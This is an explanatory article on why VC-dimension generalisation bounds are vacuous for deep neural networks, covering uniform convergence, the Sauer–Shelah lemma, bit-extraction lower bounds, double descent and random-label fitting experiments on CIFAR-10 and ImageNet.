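# Why VC-dimension bounds are vacuous for deep networks, and whether training shrinks the effective hypothesis class

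## What does a VC-dimension bound promise?

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule inferred from examples will also work on new ones. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a family of functions is. If this dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, then performance on those examples is, with high probability, a fair guide to performance on new ones.

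Deep neural networks predict well even though the families of functions they can express are so flexible that the classical guarantee becomes vacuous. One proposed explanation is that training reaches only, or strongly favours, a small part of what a network can express. To judge that proposal, we need to know what the guarantee covers and where its numbers come from.

### The setting

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a market buyer who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good. The buyer has already tried *n* mangoes and recorded the colour and softness of each, and whether it was good. A classifier is a function that labels every possible pair of colour and softness values as good or bad. A learning method uses the sample to choose a classifier from some set, the *hypothesis class* H. If the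 method separates good from bad with a straight line, H contains one function for every line and choice of which side is good. For a neural network, H contains every function that the network computes under some setting of its weights.

The theory's one substantial assumption about the data is that every labelled example, old or new, is drawn independently from the same fixed, unknown probability distribution. Such examples are called *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. The distribution can have any shape, and the labels can be noisy. The assumption sometimes fails in practice. In drug discovery, for example, chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random draw from all compounds (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). None of the bounds below apply in such a case.

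Under this assumption, every classifier has a *true error*, the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and a *training error*, the share of the sample it gets wrong. Only the training error is observable. The classical bounds control only the *generalisation gap*, which is the difference between the two. A small gap doesn't guarantee a small error. A classifier that calls every mango good will have a small gap on any decent-sized sample, but it will be wrong about every bad mango.

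### From one function to finitely many

Suppose someone fixes a single function before seeing the sample. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "mistake" with probability equal to the true error, and the training error is the share of mistakes in *n* tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray from the underlying probability:

P( gap ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

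Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a gap of at most √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ), with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 1.4 percentage points. It applies to a held-out test set because the classifier is fixed before testing, which is why the test score is trustworthy.

The argument fails on the training sample because the learner picks the function after seeing the sample. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after giving each candidate one trial shot. If enough poor archers turn up, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme case in which inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, labeled −1 below one half and +1 above. A classifier that stores the training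 labels and answers +1 everywhere else makes no training mistakes, but it is wrong on half of all new inputs, which is as bad as guessing.

The classical remedy is to ask for more: on most samples, the gap should be small for every function in the class at once. Then it is small for whichever function the learner picks, however it picks. This property is *uniform convergence*. For a finite class it follows from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Each function has a gap of ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), so the chance that any of the |H| functions does is at most |H| times that. Solving for ε again, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

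gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The effect of searching a larger class on the bound therefore depends on the ratio ln|H| / n. Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the number of functions. With 10,000 examples, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 3.0 points for a class of a million functions, about twice the limit for one function.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives a sharper bound for learners that fit the sample perfectly. A function with true error above ε makes no mistakes on *n* independent examples with probability at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H with zero training error has true error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n. For the same million functions and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.17%.

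The penalty becomes too large to be useful when the class is large relative to the data, as an example from Seldin shows. A school has 2*n* students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class contains all 2²ⁿ ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the IDs, and the sample contains *n* students. Some function fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions for the students outside the sample are no better than guesses. Those students make up at least half the school, so the function's expected error is at least one quarter. The finite-class formula gives a penalty of at least √(ln 2), or about 0.83. Guessing already achieves an error of 0.5, so a bound of 0.83 is *vacuous*, meaning that it excludes nothing of interest.

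### Infinitely many functions

There are infinitely many straight lines, so for the mango buyer ln|H| is infinite and the formula is useless as it stands. But we cannot distinguish all those lines using a finite sample. Two lines that put the same training mangoes on the same sides have the same training error. As Seldin points out, the sample does not influence the choice between them, so that choice introduces no bias. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of different labellings of the sample that the class can produce. The *growth function* G(n) is the largest number of distinct labellings that functions in H produce on any set of *n* points, and it is never more than 2ⁿ.

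One obstacle remains. The true error of a function depends on its behaviour everywhere, not only at the sample points, so functions that agree on the sample can still have different gaps. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this with an imaginary second sample of the same size, the *ghost sample*. If some function's training error is far from its true error, then its training error will probably be far from its error on the ghost sample too. In exact terms, when nε² is at least 2,

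P( some function has gap > ε ) ≤ 2 P( some function's errors on the two samples differ by > ε/2 )

The right-hand side involves only 2*n* points, on which the class produces at most G(2n) labellings. Now pair each training point with a ghost point, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two belongs to which sample. All the points are draws from the same distribution, so the swapping leaves the probabilities as they were. For any one labelling, the difference between the two errors has become an average of *n* independent coin-toss terms. By Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds ε/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/8). The union bound over labellings contributes a factor G(2n), and the ghost-sample step contributes a factor 2, for a total of 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8). Setting this equal to δ gives the VC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

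gap ≤ √( (8/n) (ln G(2n) + ln(4/δ)) )

The constants vary from book to book (von Luxburg and Schölkopf use a 4 where this version has an 8), but the bound has the same form. The logarithm of the number of labellings replaces the logarithm of the number of functions.

If the class can produce every labelling of some 2*n* points, then G(2n) = 2²ⁿ and the bound is at least √(16 ln 2), a gap of more than 330%. The bound is useful only if G(2n) grows more slowly than 2²ⁿ.

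### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class *shatters* a set of points if it contains a function for every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. For the VC dimension to be at least *d*, the class needs to shatter only one set of *d* points, not every such set.

Half-planes, the regions on either side of a straight line, have VC dimension 3. Three points that do not lie on a line have eight possible labellings, and a suitable line can produce each one. No set of four points allows every labelling. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, no line can give one label to the ends of one diagonal and the opposite label to the ends of the other. If three of the points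 lie in a row, no line can separate the middle one from the other two. In *d* dimensions, the corresponding half-spaces have VC dimension *d* + 1.

The VC dimension is useful because it fixes how fast the growth function can grow. Several mathematicians proved this independently in the early 1970s, and the result now carries the names of two of them, as the Sauer–Shelah lemma. If a class has VC dimension *k*, then for every *n* ≥ *k*

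G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k) ≤ (en/k)ᵏ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items out of *n*. Up to *k* points, the number of labellings can double with every added point. Past *k* it grows only as a polynomial. In the VC bound, ln G(2n) is then at most k ln(2en/k), which becomes negligible next to *n* as the sample grows.

For half-planes and 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap of at most about 16 percentage points. The bound is crude, at roughly twelve times the figure for a single fixed function, but it holds for infinitely many functions. However, with the same number of examples and two possible labels, a function that fits its sample perfectly is guaranteed to beat guessing only if its function class has a VC dimension of at most about forty.

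The number of parameters in a family of functions does not determine its VC dimension. The two are equal for half-spaces in *d* dimensions, which have *d* + 1 adjustable numbers and VC dimension *d* + 1. But the family of functions that label a number *x* by the sign of sin(αx), a standard counterexample, has one parameter, α, and infinite VC dimension. The points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on show why. The sign of the sine at the *i*-th point depends on whether the whole-number part of α/(2ⁱπ) is even or odd, which is given by the binary digit in the 2ⁱ place of the whole-number part of α/π. Each point depends on a different digit, so we can produce any finite string of labels by choosing those digits. (Adding a half to α/π keeps the sine from being zero at any of these points.) The next section covers how the VC dimension of a neural network relates to its number of weights.

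### A theorem about guarantees

The central result of the theory, often called its fundamental theorem, is that a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. As *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines it, the property requires that for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size that keeps every function's training error within ε of its true error with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. The achievable gap between the two errors is a constant times √( (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / n ), so keeping the gap fixed requires a sample that grows in proportion to the VC dimension. When the errors are within ε of each other, the simplest learning rule, which picks the function with the lowest training error, achieves a true error within 2ε of the best in the class.

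The "if" half follows from the VC bound and the Sauer–Shelah lemma. The "only if" half uses the same argument as the school-birthday example. If a class shatters arbitrarily large sets, then for any sample size *n* there is a shattered set of 2*n* points. If the distribution is uniform over those points and their labels are arbitrary, the sample contains no information about the labels of the points it missed, so no learner can do better than guessing.

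Infinite VC dimension means that for every sample size there is some distribution on which the guarantee fails, but the guarantee may still hold on the distribution at hand. For example, the nearest-neighbour method labels a new input by a majority vote among the *k* closest training examples. Its hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*), so VC theory gives no guarantee for it. Yet Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if *k* grows with the sample size, but more slowly, the method's true error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, for every distribution. But the number of examples needed to get close to that error depends on the distribution, and no single number is enough for all distributions.

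VC bounds are often loose even when they are finite, because the VC dimension depends only on the class. A bound built on it must therefore hold for even the worst data distribution, which may never occur in practice. A vacuous VC bound for a network means only that the size of the class alone cannot explain why the network generalises well, and is not evidence that it will generalise badly.

### Three meanings of "effective hypothesis class"

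An obvious repair is to replace the nominal class with a smaller one that reflects what training does. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that an optimisation procedure may reach only a strict subset of the class, in which case the effective capacity is lower than the nominal capacity. But researchers have used "effective class" to mean at least three different things.

The *reachable set* contains every function that a training procedure could return on some dataset, whatever its labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines this set as the "effective capacity". The procedure includes the architecture and the training recipe, for instance a particular network trained for 100 passes through the data at a particular step size. The reachable set does not depend on the task, so it can replace H in the VC bound without changing the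 proof. If it had a small VC dimension, the classical theory would apply to deep networks after all.

The *output set* contains only the functions that the procedure returns on samples from one particular task. Nagarajan and Kolter use it to get the tightest possible uniform-convergence bound, discarding every function the algorithm never picks under that task's distribution. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) defines a probabilistic variant, which keeps the functions whose probability density under training exceeds some threshold. Its stated reason is that the definition from Arpit and colleagues covers every function training can produce, regardless of how likely each one is. The output set can be far smaller than the reachable set, since it need not contain the functions that fit nonsensical labels. But it depends on the unknown distribution, so the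 architecture and training recipe are not enough to determine it.

A *function prior* excludes nothing, and instead gives the functions unequal weights. For a network, the natural choice is the probability of obtaining each function when one draws the weights at random, before any training. Unequal weights enter the theory through a small change to the union bound. Instead of dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among the functions, give each function *h* a share π(h), with the shares adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

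true error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/(π(h)δ)) / 2n )

If every function gets an equal share, 1/|H|, the penalty is the same as for a finite class. With 10,000 examples, a function with a share of one in a million has a penalty of 2.9 percentage points, however many other functions the class contains, while a share of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ raises the penalty to 83 points. The shares must be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to uncountable classes. The learner returns a probability distribution over functions, and the penalty grows with how far that distribution is from the prior.

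Evidence about one of these objects does not carry over to another without further argument. Nearest neighbours with *k* = 1 can reproduce any labelling of any set of distinct points, so its reachable set has infinite VC dimension. But if good and bad mangoes lie far apart in colour and softness, the functions it returns on almost all large samples will agree wherever mangoes actually occur.

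## Why are these bounds vacuous for deep networks?

For a two-class task, the standard VC bound can show that a network beats guessing only if there are more than 200 training examples per unit of VC dimension. A sharper version needs about 44. Deep networks have far fewer, because their VC dimension can grow with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers, and image classifiers often have more weights than training examples.

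### How large is the VC dimension?

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function. A common choice is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and the constants, and from here on "weights" refers to both. In a two-class task, the sign of the final output determines the label.

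Let d(W, L) be the largest VC dimension that any ReLU network with W weights and L layers can have. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that

c · WL log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · WL log W

where c and C are constants that are the same for all networks. Unless a network has almost as many layers as weights, the two sides are of the same order.

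The proof of the upper bound counts the ways a network can label a fixed set of inputs as its weights vary. For any setting of the weights, each ReLU is either on or off for each input. Among all settings with the same on-off pattern, the network's output on each input is a polynomial in the weights. A theorem by Hugh Warren limits how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can take, and the proof applies it one layer at a time. Each weight counts once for every layer from its own to the last, so the bound on the VC dimension is about W log W multiplied by an average depth. This average is close to L if most weights are near the input and close to 1 if most are near the output, so two networks with the same W and L can have very different bounds.

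The lower bound holds for some network of each size, not for every network. Its proof constructs a network that uses its weights as memory.

### Bit extraction

Suppose a network has to output the content of any cell in a table with 5,000 rows and 20 columns, where every cell contains a 0 or a 1. Its input is the cell's row and column, each encoded as a string of zeros with a single one. If for every possible table there is a setting of the weights that reproduces it, the network shatters all 100,000 row-column pairs.

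The construction encodes each row as a binary number between 0 and 1, such as 0.0110…, and uses that number as the weight on the row's input. Only the chosen row's input equals 1, so a single first-layer unit outputs that row's number.

The next layers extract the digits, four at a time. Each block of five layers divides the range from 0 to 1 into 16 equal intervals. For each interval, a few ReLUs compute a function that equals 1 inside the interval and 0 outside, except in a margin so thin that no 20-digit number falls in it. The interval that contains the number determines its first four digits. The block then multiplies the number by 16 and subtracts the whole-number part, which moves the remaining digits to the front for the next block. Five blocks extract all 20 digits. The last two layers select the digit in the requested column using ReLU(x + y − 1), which, for two digits x and y,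 equals 1 only if both are 1.

Bartlett and colleagues' formula gives this network 28 layers and 6,332 weights. Only the 5,000 row weights change from table to table. Its VC dimension is at least 100,000, about sixteen times the number of weights. With 50,000 rows, the network has 51,332 weights and a VC dimension of at least one million.

Extra layers raise the VC dimension because they let the network extract more bits from each weight. As an *m*-bit number increases from its lowest to its highest value, its last bit flips 2ᵐ − 1 times. The output of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers can flip at most on the order of (CW/L)ᴸ times, where C is a constant. The network can therefore extract only about L log(W/L) bits from one weight, so this technique can't give a higher lower bound.

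Training would probably never find such a setting, because the row weights have to be right to 20 binary digits, the interval functions have slopes of about four million, and the shattered points are codes for table cells rather than images. But the VC dimension of ordinary networks is too large even without such settings. A fully connected ReLU network can reproduce every linear classifier by using one unit in each layer to carry a weighted sum of the inputs forward. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and half-spaces in that many dimensions have VC dimension 3,073. Therefore, every fully connected ReLU network that classifies such images, however small, has a VC dimension of at least 3,073.

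Published estimates of the VC dimension of large practical networks are rough. The UBC learning theory lecture *Is ERM enough?* (2023) puts the VC dimension of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights and 50 layers, above one billion. That matches the product of weights and layers, 1.25 billion. But the constant c is unspecified, and the lower bound applies only to specially constructed networks, so the figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

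### An example with 50,000 images

Suppose the task is to sort 32-by-32 colour images into two classes, with 50,000 training images. For any sample size *n*, the VC bound takes the useless value of about 333% derived earlier if the VC dimension is at least 2*n*, which is 100,000 here.

For a smaller VC dimension *k*, the Sauer–Shelah lemma turns the bound into roughly √( (8k/n) ln(2en/k) ). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives

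n/k = 800 ln(2en/k)

which has the solution n/k ≈ 8,600. A guarantee that training error is within ten percentage points of true error thus requires about 8,600 examples per unit of VC dimension. The requirement for beating a coin toss is weaker. A network that makes no training errors needs a gap below 0.5, and this takes about 228 examples per unit.

| VC dimension | Example | Bound on the gap with 50,000 images | Images needed for a gap of 0.1 |
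|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | about the largest for which the bound beats guessing | 50% | 1.9 million |
| 3,073 | linear classifier on the raw images | 148% | 26 million |
| 100,000 | table network with 6,332 weights | 333% | 860 million |
| 1,000,000 | table network with 51,332 weights | 333% | 8.6 billion |

With this sample, the bound is already vacuous for a linear classifier, and depth makes it much looser.

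### Where the looseness comes from

Part of the trouble is loose constants. VC theory also contains a sharper bound for classifiers that make few training errors, and Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, complain that deep learning researchers have overlooked it. For a classifier with no training errors, and leaving out a small term for the failure probability, it is

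true error ≤ (4k/n) (ln(2n/k) + 1)

The penalty now shrinks in proportion to k/n instead of its square root, as it did for finite classes with a perfect fit. Guaranteeing a true error of 10% takes about 295 examples per unit of VC dimension instead of 8,600, and guaranteeing better accuracy than a coin toss takes about 44 instead of 228. With a VC dimension of one million, the 10% guarantee would still require about 295 million images.

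Better constants cannot make these bounds useful once the VC dimension is well above the sample size. As in the proof of the fundamental theorem, suppose the distribution is uniform over *k* shattered points with arbitrary labels. For any sample of *n* points, the class includes a function that is right on every point in the sample and wrong on all the others. This function has no training errors and a true error of at least 1 − *n*/*k*. That is at least 50%, no better than guessing, when *k* = 2*n*, and at least 95% with a VC dimension of one million and 50,000 examples. Any bound that holds for every function in the class and every distribution must allow for a gap this large between training and true error.

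So a useful bound has to give up some of that coverage. One option is to drop the worst case over distributions. Real images may be harder to shatter than codes for table cells, so one could replace G(2n) with the number of labellings the network can produce on actual images. This would help only if that number were far below 2²ⁿ. Large networks can fit random labels, as the next section discusses, which suggests that it is not. If a network can shatter the 50,000 training images together with a ghost sample of 50,000 more real images, its class contains a function that labels every training image correctly and every ghost image incorrectly.

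The bound also takes the worst case over functions. It has to cover a function that fits the training data but predicts poorly on new data, as well as the function that training returns. If training could never return the first function, the bound could exclude it and still apply to whatever training does return. This is why the idea of an effective hypothesis class is attractive.

A vacuous bound is still true. A network with a test error of 5% satisfies an upper bound of 333%. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that good generalisation after a perfect fit cannot contradict the classical theory, because the theory consists of mathematical results. Those results guarantee good generalisation only when the hypothesis class has low capacity, and deep networks don't meet that condition.

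### Larger networks often do better

The bound also gets worse as the network grows. Adding units to a layer never removes a function from the class, so the VC dimension can only stay the same or rise. If the bound were even a rough guide to performance, a network that already fits its training data perfectly should do worse on new data as it grows, because its training error can't fall any further while its capacity keeps rising.

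Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) found the opposite in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They shrank every image to 100 pixels. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which adjusts the weights in small steps computed from small batches of examples, and they added no explicit penalty for complexity. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit all 50,000 training images without error. Test error kept falling as they added more units, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples.

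Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks did better only because they could better express the true relation between images and labels. They trained a very small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced the label of every image, including the test images, with that network's prediction. The small network was perfect on the new labels, so extra units could not improve the best achievable error. They then trained networks of increasing size on 2,000 of these images, and the larger ones still had lower test error. Replacing 5% of the labels with random ones did not cause significant overfitting. The randomness of SGD does not seem to be responsible either, since a method that uses the whole training set at every step gave almost identical results.

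They concluded that something other than network size limits capacity during training. They suggested that the optimiser favours solutions with small weights, but these experiments do not identify the cause.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, combined this behaviour with the textbook account in one curve, which they called *double descent*. As a model grows, its test error first follows the textbook account, falling and then rising. It peaks around the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

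The cleanest example from Belkin and colleagues is a network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so training only sets the weights on the resulting features. Where many settings fit the data perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With 10,000 MNIST digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was useless. With more features, the error fell below its minimum from before the peak, and the limit of infinitely many features performed best. Belkin and colleagues attribute this to the choice of solution. More features allow more ways to fit the same data, including some with smaller weights, and the resulting functions are smoother.

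When they trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits, the curve looked similar. It peaked near 40,000 weights, the number of training examples times the 10 output classes, which is only about 50 hidden units. They warn that the curve is hard to observe in such networks because SGD on a small network depends heavily on its starting point and may not find the best fit.

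The peak does not always appear. Neyshabur and colleagues report only a steady decline, and Lee and Cherkassky saw no initial rise when they trained support vector machines (linear classifiers that keep the boundary as far as possible from the examples) on correctly labelled digits. When they corrupted the labels, the peak appeared, and the error in the second descent no longer fell as low as it had in the first. The experiments with clean labels agree that growing a model beyond a perfect fit often helps, and this finding is better supported than the peak. The VC dimension of an architecture is therefore a poor guide to which of two networks will do better.

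### Is the number of weights the wrong measure?

In these experiments, the horizontal axis is the number of weights or units. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that, for simpler methods, the second descent results from that choice of axis. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, but did not include neural networks.

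The tree experiment is the easiest to follow. Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree by adding leaves. Once it could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging over more and more trees. More leaves make a tree fit its data more closely, while averaging smooths the predictions. Curth and colleagues found that the second descent begins exactly where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and that switching earlier could move the peak or remove it.

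In linear regression, adding features increases the number of fitted quantities only until it reaches *n*, the number of examples. Beyond that point, the perfect fit with the smallest weights is identical to an ordinary regression on *n* combinations of the features, so further features only improve the combinations.

To replace the raw count, Curth and colleagues measure how much a prediction averages over the training labels. They write the prediction at an input x as a weighted sum of those labels, Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ, and define the effective number of parameters as

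p = n × (average over inputs of Σ sᵢ(x)²)

A nearest-neighbour method that averages the labels of the *k* closest examples has sᵢ = 1/k for each of them, so p = n/k. Averaging over more neighbours therefore gives fewer effective parameters. The value of p also depends on the inputs at which one evaluates it. A linear regression that fits its data exactly reproduces each training label at its own input, so p = n at the training inputs. At test inputs, p falls as the model grows beyond the interpolation threshold. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against p at the test inputs, the second descent became part of a U-shaped curve.

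A year later, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended this work to networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. They approximated each training step's effect on the network's predictions as a linear function of the change in weights. If training minimises squared error, adding up these effects gives each prediction as a weighted sum of training labels, plus a part that comes from the starting weights. They applied this to networks with one hidden layer that separated cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks grew, the effective number of parameters at the training images kept rising, but at the test images it fell once the networks were large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

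This is decent evidence that a wider network can learn a smoother function, at least in a small setting. The approximation requires small training steps, and Jeffares and colleagues had to lower the step size in one of their other experiments to keep it accurate. It would also probably take too much computation for very large networks. More fundamentally, p describes a network after training, and no theorem turns it into a limit on true error, though it may explain the shape of the double descent curve. Interpreting p as a measure of variance also assumes that the sᵢ do not depend on the labels, but in a trained network they do.

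### A defence of VC theory

Lee and Cherkassky make a bolder claim, that classical VC bounds fully explain double descent once people stop confusing the VC dimension with the number of weights. They are right that the two differ, as the sine functions and the table network both show. Their alternative starts from a linear classifier on N features. If all training points lie within distance 1 of the origin, they take its VC dimension to be at most

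min(‖w‖², N) + 1

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. As long as N is small, the dimension grows with every added feature. Beyond the interpolation threshold, more features allow a perfect fit with smaller weights, so ‖w‖² takes over and the dimension falls. Lee and Cherkassky inserted this estimate into the sharper bound and compared the result with the test error of classifiers trained on 800 MNIST digits, all fives and eights. The two curves matched closely. With 2,000 features, ‖w‖² was 3.3 and the test error 3.7%. If the VC dimension were really about 4, even the bound with its proved constants would give a useful limit of about 17%.

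Lee and Cherkassky's rescaling probably doesn't meet the distance condition. They scaled each feature to lie between −1 and 1, but a point with 2,000 such features can lie as far as √2000, or about 45, from the origin. Shrinking the features to fit inside the required sphere would require multiplying the weights by up to 45 to keep the predictions the same, which could raise ‖w‖² from 3.3 to 6,600. A VC dimension of that order would make the bound vacuous for 800 examples.

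Small weights alone also don't reduce the VC dimension. Halving a linear classifier's weights and bias changes none of its labels, so restricting linear classifiers to small weights rules out no labellings. The bound in terms of ‖w‖² also requires the points to keep a minimum distance from the boundary, and whether they do depends on the data.

The close match between the curves is also partly due to the constants. The proof of the bound uses the constants 4 and 2 in the formula above. Lee and Cherkassky replaced both with 1, and when they corrupted 5% of the labels, the supposed upper bound fell below the test error. They then recommended 3 and 1 for general use because these values worked on several datasets. With constants chosen this way, the formula is a fitted curve that may match the test error well but is no longer guaranteed to bound it.

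For networks in which SGD trains every layer, they use the squared weights of the output layer as the VC dimension. They present this as a hypothesis and restrict it to wide networks and classes that are easy to separate.

Lee and Cherkassky also claim more broadly that the VC dimension "certainly depends on" SGD. A VC dimension is a property of a set of functions, so this can be true only if that set is the reachable set, meaning every function that SGD could return on any data. Defending VC theory this way would require showing that the reachable set is small. Lee and Cherkassky do not show this, and their experiments with corrupted labels on the simpler linear classifiers suggest the opposite. ‖w‖² grew as they corrupted more labels, so the same training procedure reaches functions with larger weights when fitting the data requires them.

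## Can training reach every labelling?

The simplest version of the proposal is that the reachable set has a low VC dimension, so the classical bound applies to it. SGD starts from random weights and takes a limited number of steps, so it may reach only "well-behaved" functions, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues put it in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021).

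This proposal can be tested by replacing every training label with one of ten classes picked at random. Every classifier then has a true error of 90%. If the reachable set were small enough to guarantee that training error is within ten points of true error, training error could not fall below 80%.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had already run this test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, the original version of that article. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to train small versions of two image-recognition networks, Inception and AlexNet, and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. They gave each image a random label that stayed fixed throughout training, and left the architectures and SGD settings unchanged.

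| Network, without regularisers | Weights | Test error after training on true labels | Training error on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 14.3% | 0% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1.65 million | 18.0% | 0% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 23.9% | 0.18% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 47.6% | 0% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 49.5% | 0.66% |

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network during training. After training on random labels, every network necessarily had a test error of about 90%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet with random labels, using about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It reached a training error of 4.8%, although they had not tuned any settings for the purpose.

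The networks also reached a perfect fit when Zhang and colleagues rearranged the pixels of all images in the same way, rearranged each image differently, or replaced the images with random noise. They started to fit the scrambled and noise images sooner than they fitted real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

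Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) gives more recent figures for a network with three convolutional layers. According to the paper's fitted curves, the network gets 95% of the CIFAR-10 training labels right after about 12 passes through the data with true labels, 36 with random labels and 31 with random pixels.

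Regularisers, which are additions to training that favour simpler functions, did little to stop the networks from fitting random labels. Inception and the network with three hidden layers still fitted them perfectly with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. With data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the images, Inception needed longer training, but its error on the randomly labelled training images stayed below 1%. Regularisers were also not essential for good performance on the true labels. Turning off both weight decay and cropping raised Inception's test error from 11.0% to 14.3%.

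AlexNet was an exception, because it failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay. Weight decay may therefore shrink the set of labellings that training can reach. But weight decay lowered AlexNet's test error on the true labels only from 23.9% to 22.6%, so its failure to fit random labels explains little of how well it generalizes.

### What VC dimension does this imply?

Training on random labels gives a way to rule out a small reachable set without VC dimension. Images with random labels satisfy the theory's assumption about the data, since each example is an independent draw from a distribution in which the label is unrelated to the image. On that distribution every classifier has a true error of 90%, yet training returned functions with no training errors. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if the effective class were simple, training error would have to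 be high too. So with 50,000 examples, no bound that covers the whole reachable set and every distribution can guarantee a gap of less than 90 percentage points between training error and true error.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma turns this result into an estimate of the VC dimension. Take *n* images and two possible labels, and suppose that training can fit more than half of the 2ⁿ labellings exactly. The reachable set then produces more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ labellings of these images. By the lemma, a class with VC dimension *k* produces at most

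C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)

The full sum, up to C(n,n), equals 2ⁿ. Its terms are symmetric about the middle, so stopping at a *k* below n/2 gives at most half of that. The VC dimension of the reachable set must therefore be at least n/2, or 25,000 for the CIFAR-10 training images. This means there are at most two examples per unit of VC dimension, while even the sharper bound for perfect fits needs about 44 to beat guessing.

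No one can train a network on all 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many they tried. But fitting even one is strong evidence if that labelling is really random. A procedure that could fit fewer than 5% of all labellings would fail on a random one more than 95% of the time. One success therefore suggests that the procedure can fit at least 5%, which by the lemma requires a VC dimension of about 24,800. By contrast, a class with a VC dimension of 220, about the largest for which the standard bound beats guessing here, produces at most about 2²⁰⁴⁰ labellings, so the chance that a random labelling is one of them is less than 1 in 2⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰.

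The experiments used ten classes, but the result carries over to two. If the classes are merged into two groups of five, a label chosen at random from the ten is equally likely to fall in either group, and a network that fits the original labels also fits the merged ones.

The fit also doesn't have to be exact. One function can fit many different random labellings with 1% errors, but at most about 2⁰·⁰⁸ⁿ of them. The procedure must still produce about 2⁰·⁹²ⁿ distinct labellings, which requires a VC dimension of about n/3. For ImageNet, with 4.8% errors, the same calculation gives a VC dimension of about 256,000, or about a fifth of the number of images.

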